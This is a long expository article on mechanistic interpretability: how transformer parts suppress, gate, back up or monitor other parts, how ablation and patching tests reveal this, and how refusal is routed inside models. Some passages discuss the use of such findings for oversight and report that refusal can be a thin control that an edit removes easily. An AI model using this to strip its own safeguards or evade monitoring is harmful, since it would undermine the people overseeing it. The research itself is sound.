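# Finding parts of a language model that monitor or control other parts

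## What it means for one part of a model to control another

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score for every possible next word or word fragment. The dominant design is the transformer, a stack of layers in which many small components each perform fixed arithmetic on the output of earlier layers. Developers choose the training procedure, but training determines what each component computes, and nobody writes it down. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work it out afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the field as the study of how a model computes its output, through its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) and its parameters (the weights set by training).

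Some components of a language model appear to act on others. Researchers have described attention heads that cancel what earlier heads produced, and heads that seem to take over when an experimenter deletes another. They usually call these effects suppression, gating, backup or monitoring, and can easily claim more with these words than their measurements support. "Control" here means that one component's arithmetic systematically affects what happens to another's output, and does not imply intention.

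The goals that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets for the field include watching a model's internals for signs of dangerous reasoning and changing the mechanisms behind that reasoning. Both can fail if the people overseeing the model misjudge how its parts depend on one another. If deleting a part barely changes a harmful behaviour, for example, that part may never have mattered, or another part may have made up for its loss.

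### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token position it keeps one running vector, the residual stream, which starts as a vector representing the token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the picture of the stream as a shared channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Saying that a component "reads" the stream only means that it multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix. The component then computes something and "writes" the result, which only means that it adds a vector back to the stream. The stream's vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so different components can exchange signals along different directions without interfering.

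Whatever a component writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later component removes it. Components can only add to the stream, so a later one removes something by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this, which they called memory management.

The components that write are attention heads and MLP neurons. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions into the current one. Some of its matrices set how much weight each earlier position gets, and others set what the head copies and in what form. An MLP neuron is one unit of a layer's feed-forward block. It takes its input from a single position, computes one number, and writes a fixed direction multiplied by that number.

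Heads and neurons don't correspond neatly to concepts, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated ones. Researchers therefore also work with features, which are directions in the activations that represent a recognisable concept. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder does something similar for the computation inside an MLP block. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if its activation predicts the concept and is also causally relevant to it. They also warn that finding one direction for a concept such as refusal does not show that it is the only one.

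After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix. The result is a logit for every token in the vocabulary, a raw score that a further function, the softmax, turns into a probability. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too. Let *u* be the output direction for some token, *e* the starting vector, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on the vectors that the components wrote. Then

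logit = *u*·(*e* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ + …) = *u*·*e* + *u*·*w*₁ + *u*·*w*₂ + …

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that this identity gives each component its own share of the score, *u*·*w*, called its direct logit attribution. This share leaves out the component's effects through later components, which is where control would show up. The identity also omits a rescaling step in which the model divides the stream by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so deleting one component slightly changes how much all the others count.

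### Signals travel forward only

While a model processes one token, information flows only from lower layers to higher ones. A later component can therefore control only what happens to an earlier component's output, which it can cancel, amplify or leave alone. It can't change the earlier component's activation, which has already been computed.

A model's deeper layers mostly cannot influence its earlier layers, even when it processes the next token. Attention lets a new position read from old ones, but *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) explains that a state at a given layer cannot draw on past states from that layer or any deeper one. In an example from *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026), the model settles the meaning of an ambiguous word at its sixth block, and blocks one to five still lack the answer when they process the words that follow. Developers accept this restriction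 because it lets them train on all positions of a text at once.

Deep layers can affect shallow ones only through the text the model writes. They determine which token the model emits, and that token becomes input to the first layer on the next step. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) calculates that with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. A model that writes out its reasoning produces many tokens, so over a paragraph a deep component can affect a shallow one quite a lot, through words that a person could also read.

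Neural networks can be built so that deep layers influence the shallow layers of the next step through more than the written text. Tirosh and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters that feed their own distribution over likely next tokens back into the input alongside the chosen token. This lets a deep layer pass much more information to the shallow layers of the next step than the chosen token alone could carry.

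### Four relations and what would show each

A **suppressor** lowers a signal that another part writes. A negative contribution to a logit is not enough to establish this, because a component may lower a token's logit for reasons unrelated to its supposed target. To test for suppression, the experimenter removes the target's output from the candidate's input, leaves the rest in place, and checks whether the negative write goes away. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) reports such a test in a four-layer model, where six of the eight heads in one layer wrote against the output of an earlier head. After that layer, a measure of how much of the earlier head's signal remained in the residual stream was 0.12 in normal runs and 0.91 when that signal was removed from the later heads' input.

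A **gate** is a part whose state determines whether another signal goes on to affect the output. Its own contribution to the score can be tiny, unlike that of a suppressor, which works by subtracting from the score. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) studied how models turn the recognition of sensitive content into a refusal, and proposed that the gate in Qwen3-8B is a single attention head, out of 1,152, that supplies less than 1% of the direct logit attribution. To test for a gate, an experimenter swaps the part's activation between two prompts (activation patching) and checks whether the downstream signal starts or stops. Frank's definition is weaker than the word "gate" suggests, because it requires only that the gate *influence* whether the later cascade begins. A gate can also work by switching off. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the gates are features that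 favour the answer "No" and must switch off before the model reports anything unusual.

A **backup** is a part that contributes more to the output when another part, the primary, is removed. To find one, an experimenter ablates (deletes) the same candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the primary part. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) proves that testing only the intact model may not be enough, because a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect there as a component that does nothing. The paper's method therefore scores each candidate by how much the size of its ablation effect grows once the primary part is removed.

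An **internal monitor** is a part whose activity tracks the state of another part and changes what the model does or says as a result. Tracking and changing behaviour can occur separately. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) takes this distinction from the psychologists Nelson and Narens, who in 1990 divided thinking into a level that does the task and a level above it that receives information about accuracy and adjusts behaviour. A system may receive this information without adjusting its behaviour. It may also apply a blanket policy, such as always hedging, without information about which of its answers are wrong.

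To test whether part of a model monitors a state, an experimenter changes that state while keeping the text the same. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a hidden state encoding a contrary belief and checked whether the model's report about itself changed. This links the report to the state but doesn't identify the part that connects them. To identify that part, an experimenter would also have to hold the candidate monitor fixed and find that the report no longer changes with the state.

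A suppressor's activity also tracks another part and changes the output, so every suppressor technically meets the definition of a monitor. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, sets stricter conditions for a model's descriptions of its own states. The description must be accurate, must depend causally on the state without going through text the model has already produced, and must rest on an internal record *that* the model is in the state. A model pushed towards the word "love" might complete "I am thinking about" with "love" and meet the other conditions without any such record. The experimenters did not demonstrate this last condition directly. How much of this to require before using the word "monitor" is partly a choice of terms, but evidence that a part meets the loose definition should not be treated as evidence that it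 meets the strict one.

### Carrying information and acting on it

Every later component receives the running total of earlier outputs, so traces of one component's output appear throughout the network. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can often detect them. Detecting them shows that the information is present, but in practice information can be present without anything in the model depending on it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a model had picked the wrong candidate answer. A probe on the last layer still recovered the right one 74% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate.

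In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used interventions to measure the gap between what a probe can decode from a model and what affects the model's answers. They studied a truthfulness probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model, instructed to deceive, judged statements true or false. They broke the probe down into sparse-autoencoder features and ranked these first by how closely they aligned with the probe, then by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The tops of the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

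A component from which another component's state can be read is at most a candidate monitor. It counts as a monitor, suppressor or gate when changing its input changes the outcome by way of that component's own output.

### A worked example

Suppose one component, the proposer, adds 4 to the logit of some token. A later component, the suppressor, reads the stream along the same direction and subtracts half of the value there. It subtracts 2, so the net contribution is 2.

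If the proposer is deleted, the suppressor has 0 to act on and subtracts 0, so the net is 0. The deletion lowers the net by only 2, although direct logit attribution had attributed 4 to the proposer. The suppressor applied the same rule before and after the deletion, and nothing switched on in response, but the smaller drop makes it look as if the model repaired half the damage.

A true backup, by contrast, adds nothing while the proposer is present and 3 when it is absent. Deleting the proposer therefore lowers the total by only 1, from 4 to 3.

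| State of the model | Proposer with suppressor | Proposer with backup |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 − 2 = 2 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Proposer at half strength | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Proposer deleted | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Second part deleted | 4 | 4 |
| Both deleted | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, deleting the first part lowers the total by less than the expected 4. The second part's signed contribution also rises in both, from −2 to 0 for the suppressor and from 0 to 3 for the backup, so sorting components by whether their contribution rose would group the two together. The size of the second part's own ablation effect distinguishes them. Deleting the suppressor changes the total by 2 while the proposer is present and by 0 once the proposer is gone, whereas the effect of deleting the backup grows from 0 to 3. Gong and colleagues' score detects this growth.

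The half-strength row also distinguishes the suppressor from the backup. As the proposer weakens, the suppressor's contribution follows a straight line from −2 through −1 to 0, while the backup's stays flat and then jumps. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) build their argument on this difference in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They point out that a deletion gives only one data point, which cannot distinguish a component that switches on from one that was responding in proportion all along. They gradually varied the strength of an earlier signal in four models judging statements true or false, and 68 of the 81 later directions they tested fitted a straight line. Of those 68, 52 opposed the earlier signal, as the suppressor does here, and already did so before any deletion.

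## Three readings of the evidence

Some researchers conclude from results like those of Ahmad and colleagues that much of what looks like control inside language models is just ordinary connections between parts. Others, studying different behaviours, have found parts that seem to specialise in controlling other parts. It is also possible that such controls exist but use very little of the information in the model.

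Researchers offer these readings of their own results and have not split into opposing camps over them. The experiments cover different tasks and models, and all three readings could be true of different parts of the same model. For example, a model might suppress copied words through fixed wiring, while its refusals depend on a few identifiable attention heads.

### Localised control

On this reading, training produces specialised parts that determine whether another part's signal takes effect, and experimenters can find them by intervening. Part of the evidence comes from Frank, who describes four models whose outputs on Chinese political topics differed sharply. Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94% of cases, while GLM-4-9B answered accurately in 88%. Yet a probe could identify politically sensitive prompts from the activations of all four models with 94 to 99% accuracy. Detecting the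 topic therefore does not determine the response, and some later step must link the two. Frank calls that step policy routing and describes it as "a sparse, causally structured interface between content detection and aligned behavior".

Frank argues that a gate attention head starts the refusal process and later heads strengthen the signal. Frank calls this arrangement "sparse without being pointlike" and does not argue that one head contains the refusal policy.

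*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* applies a similar description to a different behaviour. The experimenters added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They concluded that features sensitive to this disturbance switch off the gate features that favour answering "No". No single attention head was critical. "Localised" here means a limited set of features in the MLP blocks, fed by very many weak signals.

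The clearest division of labour comes from *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), where the model had to report the position of an injected signal. Its gate heads affected whether it reported a position at all, and its router heads affected which position it named. When the experimenters replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run without the injection, the model mostly stopped reporting, even though the router heads still carried the injected signal. They then combined gate outputs from an injection at one position with router outputs from an injection at another. When the model named a position, it mainly followed the router outputs. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) similarly divides safety behaviour among heads that detect harmful content, heads that write a refusal signal and a set of safety neurons.

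Some behaviours don't divide like this. *Test, then Route* (2026) studied rules stated in the prompt that require a model to check a condition and respond accordingly. In all three models tested, the same heads carried both the rule's mapping and its outcome. The paper found no separate routing heads, so a model can evidently choose between responses without a distinct part for choosing.

### Fixed wiring

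On this reading, apparent controllers always respond in proportion to their input. None of them switches on when something is missing, and none specifically targets another part to counteract it. This is a stronger claim than that they apply fixed weights, which is true of every part of a trained transformer, including gates.

Ahmad and colleagues write that "compensation is a standing coefficient", meaning that a deletion releases an opposition that was already at work in the undamaged model. Two further findings support this. The same response appears in the base models, before post-training, and the weights alone partly predict how strong each component's response will be. If the response can be estimated from the undamaged model's weights, the damage did not create it.

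In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) makes a related argument that components write against every token in every context, so a negative write does not show that the model is singling out the token it lowers. Oskin attributes most of this activity to maintaining the residual stream. In a twelve-layer model trained for the study, a fixed linear map of the state entering a layer accounted for 74% of what the layer added, whatever token the model was about to predict. Replacing one layer's output with the map's output left the model's predicted token unchanged in a median of 92% of cases.

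Oskin's method ranks components by direct logit attribution, so it misses any component that acts only through later ones. Frank's gate is close to that kind of component because its direct contribution is tiny. Oskin's failure to find circuits that suppress particular tokens is evidence against dedicated suppressors at the output, but we can infer little from it about gates.

The evidence from Ahmad and colleagues is also narrow. They studied one true-or-false task at a single answer token, and selected directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. They believe deletion produced the appearance of self-repair, and they warn that their own tools could also produce an illusion.

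### A thin control

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, accepts that refusal is a control and asks what information it uses. The paper proposes that post-training adds only a shallow control to a model whose understanding is much deeper.

Some of the evidence comes from checkpoints that OLMo-3's developers released from throughout its training. Reblitz-Richardson used them to track the model's directions for moral content and for refusal, comparing directions by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones. The directions for moral content formed during pretraining. Post-training rotated them once, to a cosine of 0.757 with their earlier form, after which they stayed stable. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest precursor in the base model, so post-training had built it largely from scratch.

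The causal evidence comes from swapping activations between matched harmful and harmless requests. Reblitz-Richardson restricted the swap to a growing number of moral directions and measured what share of the full swap's effect it reproduced. As the number of directions grew from 1 to 16, the share rose from 0.05 to 0.66 for the model's moral judgement. For refusal, it levelled off at about a quarter, roughly what a single direction for harm could account for. This suggests that the model's judgement depended on the moral information in these directions, but that refusal mostly did not.

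The experiment used only 42 pairs of requests, and a confidence interval for the gap between judgement and refusal included zero. The argument therefore depends on the levelling-off, which also appeared when Reblitz-Richardson analysed two batches of requests separately.

### What each reading predicts

The readings lead to different expectations for the same experiments, though not for all of them.

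| Experiment | Localised control | Fixed wiring | Thin control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken an earlier signal by degrees | Some parts change state at a threshold | Responses follow a straight line | No distinct prediction |
| Swap a small set of parts between prompts | The downstream response starts or stops | Many parts each shift a little | The response changes, if the swap carries the right cue |
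| Compare opposition to a suspected target with opposition to other tokens | The target meets more opposition | All tokens meet about the same | No distinct prediction |
| Widen the swap to more of what the model knows | Depends on the control | No distinct prediction | The effect on the control soon levels off |
| Look for the same part in the base model | Weak or absent, for behaviours that post-training adds | Already present | The knowledge is present, the control is not |

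Localised and thin control are compatible, because a small set of parts can respond to a narrow cue. Thin control is also compatible with fixed wiring, because it could work by fixed proportions. Localised control and fixed wiring conflict most, over thresholds and targets. Whether a mechanism is present in the base model is weaker evidence for choosing between them, because post-training can add a proportional response as easily as a switch.

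### Does compensation switch on or stand ready?

Gong and colleagues tested whether they could find eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model. Ranking heads by the effect of deleting them from the intact model barely separated the backups from other heads, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the primary heads were removed scored 0.94.

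A fixed rule can produce the same pattern as a component switching on. Suppose a component always adds 3 and also subtracts 3 in response to an earlier signal. It contributes nothing in the intact model, and 3 once the signal is gone. The half-strength test distinguishes the two, because this component contributes 1.5 there, whereas the true backup in the earlier example contributes 0. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength in GPT-2 small, on the circuit that contains these backups, and seven of the ten heads they could reach followed a straight line, which leaves three unexplained.

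Both kinds of response may occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch material from earlier in the text, one at a time from Pythia-410M. Heads that suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it, as expected if the wiring is fixed, while the backup heads contributed more. The paper then left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct input to selected later heads. The copy-suppressing heads again suppressed less, but the backup heads did not contribute more. Whatever drives the backup heads must reach them less directly, so a simple proportional response to the missing heads does not explain their behavior. The indirect route could still be a chain of proportional responses.

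### Is suppression aimed at a target?

A component can lower a token's score without being specific to that token, so it helps to check whether it lowers other tokens' scores as much. Oskin made this comparison and found no difference between a token the model had nearly chosen and tokens it was never likely to choose.

A component's target can also be another component's output. In the four-layer model described earlier, later heads cancelled one particular head's write. The gate features in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* are also suppressed by specific features. When the experimenters removed the features that normally hold one gate down, its activation roughly doubled, while removing control features left it about the same. Thousands of components could each oppose something specific and still add up to similar opposition for every token. Oskin's result therefore rules out opposition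 targeted at particular tokens, but not opposition targeted at particular components' outputs.

### What does refusal read?

The thin reading fits OLMo-3 best, and Reblitz-Richardson reports exceptions to it. In Llama-3.1-8B, a swap confined to the moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the full effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, so refusal in that model draws on moral content about as broadly as judgement does. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive. GPT-OSS-20B appears to refuse in response to a harm cue, but the evidence is a correlation between directions, without a swap to test it. The finding that refusal depends only on harm is therefore limited to OLMo-3, with partial support from GPT-OSS-20B.

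Another question is when the refusal mechanism uses the model's detection of harm. If detection simply fed forward into refusal, pushing the model's activations towards "harmful" at an early layer should produce a refusal. In the multilingual model examined in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the effect of a single push faded before it reached the output, but repeating the push at every step as the model wrote its answer restored much of the refusal behaviour. This kind of control extends over a whole reply, so an experiment confined to one forward pass would miss part of it.

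### Does a model track its own state?

A model may report an injected thought because the injection makes it more inclined to say "Yes", rather than because it monitors itself. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that this general lean towards agreement explained the apparent detection in Llama-3.1-8B. The test used unrelated questions whose correct answer is "No", such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Injection raised the score for "Yes" by as much on these as on the question about injected thoughts.

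*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used the larger Gemma3-27B and reports no false alarms on trials without an injection. That result doesn't rule out a bias towards "Yes" caused by the injection itself, which would not appear on those trials. A test with opposite directions is better evidence against such a bias. If detection depended on one "say yes" direction, a vector and its reverse could not both trigger it, but both did in 23% of pairs built from concepts the model often detected. The position-naming experiment also helps, since a bias towards "Yes" would not enable a model to name the right position.

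Models may detect that something is odd without detecting that the cause is internal. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites work by Singh and colleagues in which models could not reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to their input. Detecting only the oddity would still meet the loose definition of an internal monitor, but not the strict one.

### Would any of this hold up as a tool for oversight?

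If localised controls exist, an overseer could in principle watch or strengthen them, but would have to find them again in each new model. Frank screened nine models beyond the three studied closely and found candidate heads in each, but did not establish that these heads do the same job. Frank advises auditors not to assume that such heads stay in the same place from one model generation to the next.

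The fixed-wiring reading matters more for the auditor's methods. Ahmad and colleagues point out that standard deletions remove an amount of signal that the experimenter does not choose and that varies from prompt to prompt. In Oskin's twelve-layer model, removing the largest contributors to a prediction lowered its score by only 42 to 50% of the sum of their contributions. An auditor who relied only on deletions or only on summed contributions could misjudge how much a part matters.

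Reblitz-Richardson argues that refusal is a thin control, which depends on so little that an edit can easily remove it while leaving the model's moral knowledge intact. The proposed remedy is to train the heads that write the refusal signal to respond to the moral content that the model's judgement already uses. Nobody has yet shown that this would make refusal harder to remove, or what harm it might do to the model in other respects.

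## How to test whether one part acts on another

Experiments to determine whether a model contains localised controls, fixed wiring or thin controls differ a great deal in what they can establish. The simplest measure only what a part adds to the output. More demanding ones change a single connection between two parts, or remove a suspected controller and measure whether later parts behave differently.

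Most of these tests measure the output as a logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of one particular wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this to probability because components add to logits. A component that adds 2 to a logit might raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components have already added. But the logit difference can also rise because the wrong answer's logit fell, so an intervention that only damages the model can look like one that helps it.

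### Measuring a part's contribution, then removing it

Direct logit attribution needs one run of the model and no intervention. It can identify components that raise or lower an answer's logit, but it doesn't measure their effects on other components.

In ablation, the experimenter goes further and changes the model, replacing a component's output and checking whether the behaviour remains. The result depends on the replacement value, and there are three common choices.

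Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results with this method in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They suspected that later components rely on the average output as a kind of constant, so zeroing the output removes more than the information of interest.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts. This removes whatever varies between those prompts and keeps whatever they share, so the choice of prompts matters. Wang and colleagues studied how a model chooses between two names, one of which appears twice. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would have kept the information that a name was repeated.

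Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on some other prompt. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites Chan and colleagues, who favour this method because replacing the output with zeros or an average takes a model too far from activations it could actually produce.

Whichever value the experimenter picks, a drop in performance shows only that the component mattered to the answer. The component may have affected the output directly or through any later component.

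### Necessity and sufficiency

Resample ablation is one form of activation patching. The experimenter saves an activation from the model's run on one prompt and inserts it into the run on another prompt, chosen to differ from the first in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Both are English sentences about a landmark's location, so the swap identifies components that handle *which* landmark it is, but cannot find components that work the same way on both prompts.

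The swap can go in two directions. In noising, the experimenter runs the model on the normal ("clean") prompt and inserts an activation from the altered ("corrupted") one. If the behaviour breaks, the clean activation was necessary for it. In denoising, the experimenter runs the corrupted prompt and inserts a clean activation. If the behaviour returns, that activation was sufficient to restore it.

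A part can be necessary for a behavior without being sufficient for it, and vice versa. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects the combination raises the logit for "Prize". Noising, which tests necessity, finds the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising, which tests sufficiency, finds only the neuron, because restoring the head's output leaves "Peace" corrupted. Denoising can therefore miss parts that work only in combination. Noising can miss any part that has a substitute, because the substitute still works when that part is corrupted.

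Both tests also put the model into a state that no single prompt would produce. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews the dispute over how much this matters. Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap confined to a few directions can succeed through a normally dormant parallel pathway, and Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that several kinds of intervention commonly push activations away from the model's natural ones, and analysed when this is harmless. A successful swap shows what a part can do to the output, but it takes further evidence to show that the part does this in ordinary use.

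### Changing one connection

Path patching changes the input of one chosen receiver, whereas ordinary patching changes what every later component receives. The experimenter runs the model on the original prompt but computes the receiver's input as if the sender had produced its output from the other prompt. Attention heads between the two keep their original outputs. Everything after the receiver then runs as usual, so any change in the answer must have passed through the connection from sender to receiver.

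Path patching helps find controllers because it can distinguish two arrangements, described by Heimersheim and Nanda, that ordinary patching cannot. In mediation, component A affects the output only through component B. In calibration, A affects the output directly, while B reads A's signal and boosts or cancels it. B is a suppressor if it cancels the signal. Patching A's whole output gives the same kind of result in both cases, but path patching finds a direct connection from A to the output only under calibration.

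The most demanding test is to remove or alter the suspected controller and then measure what later parts do. Depending on the hypothesis, researchers might measure a later head's attention, its output, or how much the answer now depends on that head. Gong and colleagues measure the last of these in the score they use to find backups, described earlier.

Any large deletion might disturb later parts, so this kind of test needs controls. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the real primary heads in depth and in the damage their removal did. When they removed these sets, the test identified the known backups with a score of only 0.40, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.94 when they removed the real primary heads. The backups were therefore responding to the loss of particular heads. In a second control, they removed the primary heads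 while holding the later heads they had identified at their outputs from the intact model. Performance fell sharply, which shows that the change in those later heads had been preserving it.

Frank's search for the gates behind refusal, which a later section describes, combines several of these tests.

### How GPT-2 small avoids the repeated name

The best-known use of path patching is Wang and colleagues' 2022 study of GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They gave it sentences that first mention Mary and John going to a store and then break off after "John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the model has to avoid predicting "John", which appears twice. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

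The researchers worked backwards from the output. They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits, using replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number) did the most to promote the correct name. Two other heads worked against it and are discussed in the next section.

The three helpful heads put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" on average, and appeared to copy whatever name they attended to. To check this, the researchers used the weights to calculate what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers.

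A head that copies whatever it attends to would copy "John" if it attended to "John", so something must direct its attention to "Mary". An attention head's attention to each earlier position depends on comparing a query, a vector computed at the current position, with a key computed at that earlier position. Wang and colleagues patched only the path from each earlier head to the name movers' queries. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. When all four were patched at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". In normal operation, these four heads therefore keep the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, with S for the subject of the sentence.

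They then tested whether the inhibition heads send the name itself ("avoid John"), its place in the sentence ("avoid the second name"), or both. Using sentences that reversed some of these signals, they found that both had an effect and that position mattered more. Together, the two signals accounted for the whole difference in the name movers' attention.

The position signal comes from still earlier heads that detect repetition. Wang and colleagues replaced those heads' outputs with their outputs on sentences with altered position signals. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% of the drop they got from patching the inhibition heads directly. Using outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions lowered it by less than 8% of that drop.

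By the definitions used so far, the inhibition heads are closer to gates than to suppressors. They change what the name movers copy but have little direct effect on the logits, so direct logit attribution would have missed them. They can control the name movers from earlier in the network because they change what those later heads read.

Wang and colleagues tested their account by changing only the text. If the model finds the subject by detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

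The full circuit has 26 heads and achieves 87% of the model's logit difference when the researchers ablate everything else, but it is incomplete. They looked for groups of heads whose ablation affected the circuit and the whole model differently, and found some for which the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. When they ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

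### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains such surprises by how a component combines its inputs. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes its own share. The table shows the output for two inputs, where 1 means an input has its clean value and 0 means it has its corrupted value.

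| First input | Second input | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts in the top row and corrupts one input. The AND output falls from 1 to 0 and the ADDER output from 2 to 1, but the OR output stays at 1. An experimenter who ablates one part at a time would therefore conclude that neither input to the OR gate matters, even though removing both would reduce the output to 0. This is why single ablations miss backups and underrate the parts that have them. Denoising starts in the bottom row and restores one input. The OR and ADDER outputs rise to 1, and the AND output stays at 0.

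Chen and colleagues use this to classify a task's important connections. They search for the connections twice, once by noising and once by denoising. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

The labels were checked in GPT-2 small, on the indirect object task, by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did very little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as expected of backups, while the AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

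The labels depend on the two searches returning about the same number of connections. If the noising search returns many more, it will include some ADDER connections that the denoising search left out, and the rule will mislabel them as AND. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the numbers equal, as a working assumption about the right cut-off. Their searches also measure how far the output moves but not in which direction, so the three labels don't separate parts that support an answer from parts that oppose it.

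Real components rarely behave as pure gates. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure the same property on a continuous scale. They compare a component with the paths that go around it, and define the interaction between the two as

interaction = *Y*(both clean) − *Y*(only the component clean) − *Y*(only the other paths clean) + *Y*(neither clean),

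where *Y* is the output. Applied to the table, with the first input as the component and the second as everything else, this gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for AND, 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR, and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for ADDER. In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 had a negative interaction, which fits a head with backups. Inhibition head 8.6 had a positive one, which fits a head whose effect depends on what other heads are doing.

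The paper proves that the noising estimate of a component's effect equals the denoising estimate plus this interaction, so the two methods can rank the same heads differently. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.15 on the indirect object task in the larger GPT-2 medium, compared with 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differed by a single word. Switching methods doesn't solve the problem, because noising underestimates the effect of the backup heads and denoising assigns almost no effect to the heads that detect the repeated name.

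Scores for single heads also fail to predict the effect of corrupting a group. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by 3.68. When they corrupted only the 26 heads in the circuit, it fell by about 4.7. With the circuit corrupted, the other 118 heads evidently pushed the output towards the wrong name on balance.

### Looking for connections in the weights

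All the interventions so far use particular prompts, and their results may not hold for others. Researchers can also look for connections in the weights, which are the same for every prompt. Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score that measures how far the directions one head writes to overlap with the directions a later head reads from. If **W**₁ is the matrix that determines what the earlier head writes, and **W**₂ is the matrix through which the later head reads, then

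composition score = ‖**W**₁**W**₂‖ / (‖**W**₁‖ · ‖**W**₂‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the earlier head writes only to directions that the later one ignores, the product is zero and so is the score.

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tried this score on connections that Wang and colleagues had already established in GPT-2 small. It did not reliably rate them above connections between random heads. They reasoned that a connection might use only a small part of each head. They therefore split each head's matrix by singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

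**W** = *s*₁**u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + *s*₂**u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

Each piece connects one input direction to one output direction with strength *s*. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 of them.

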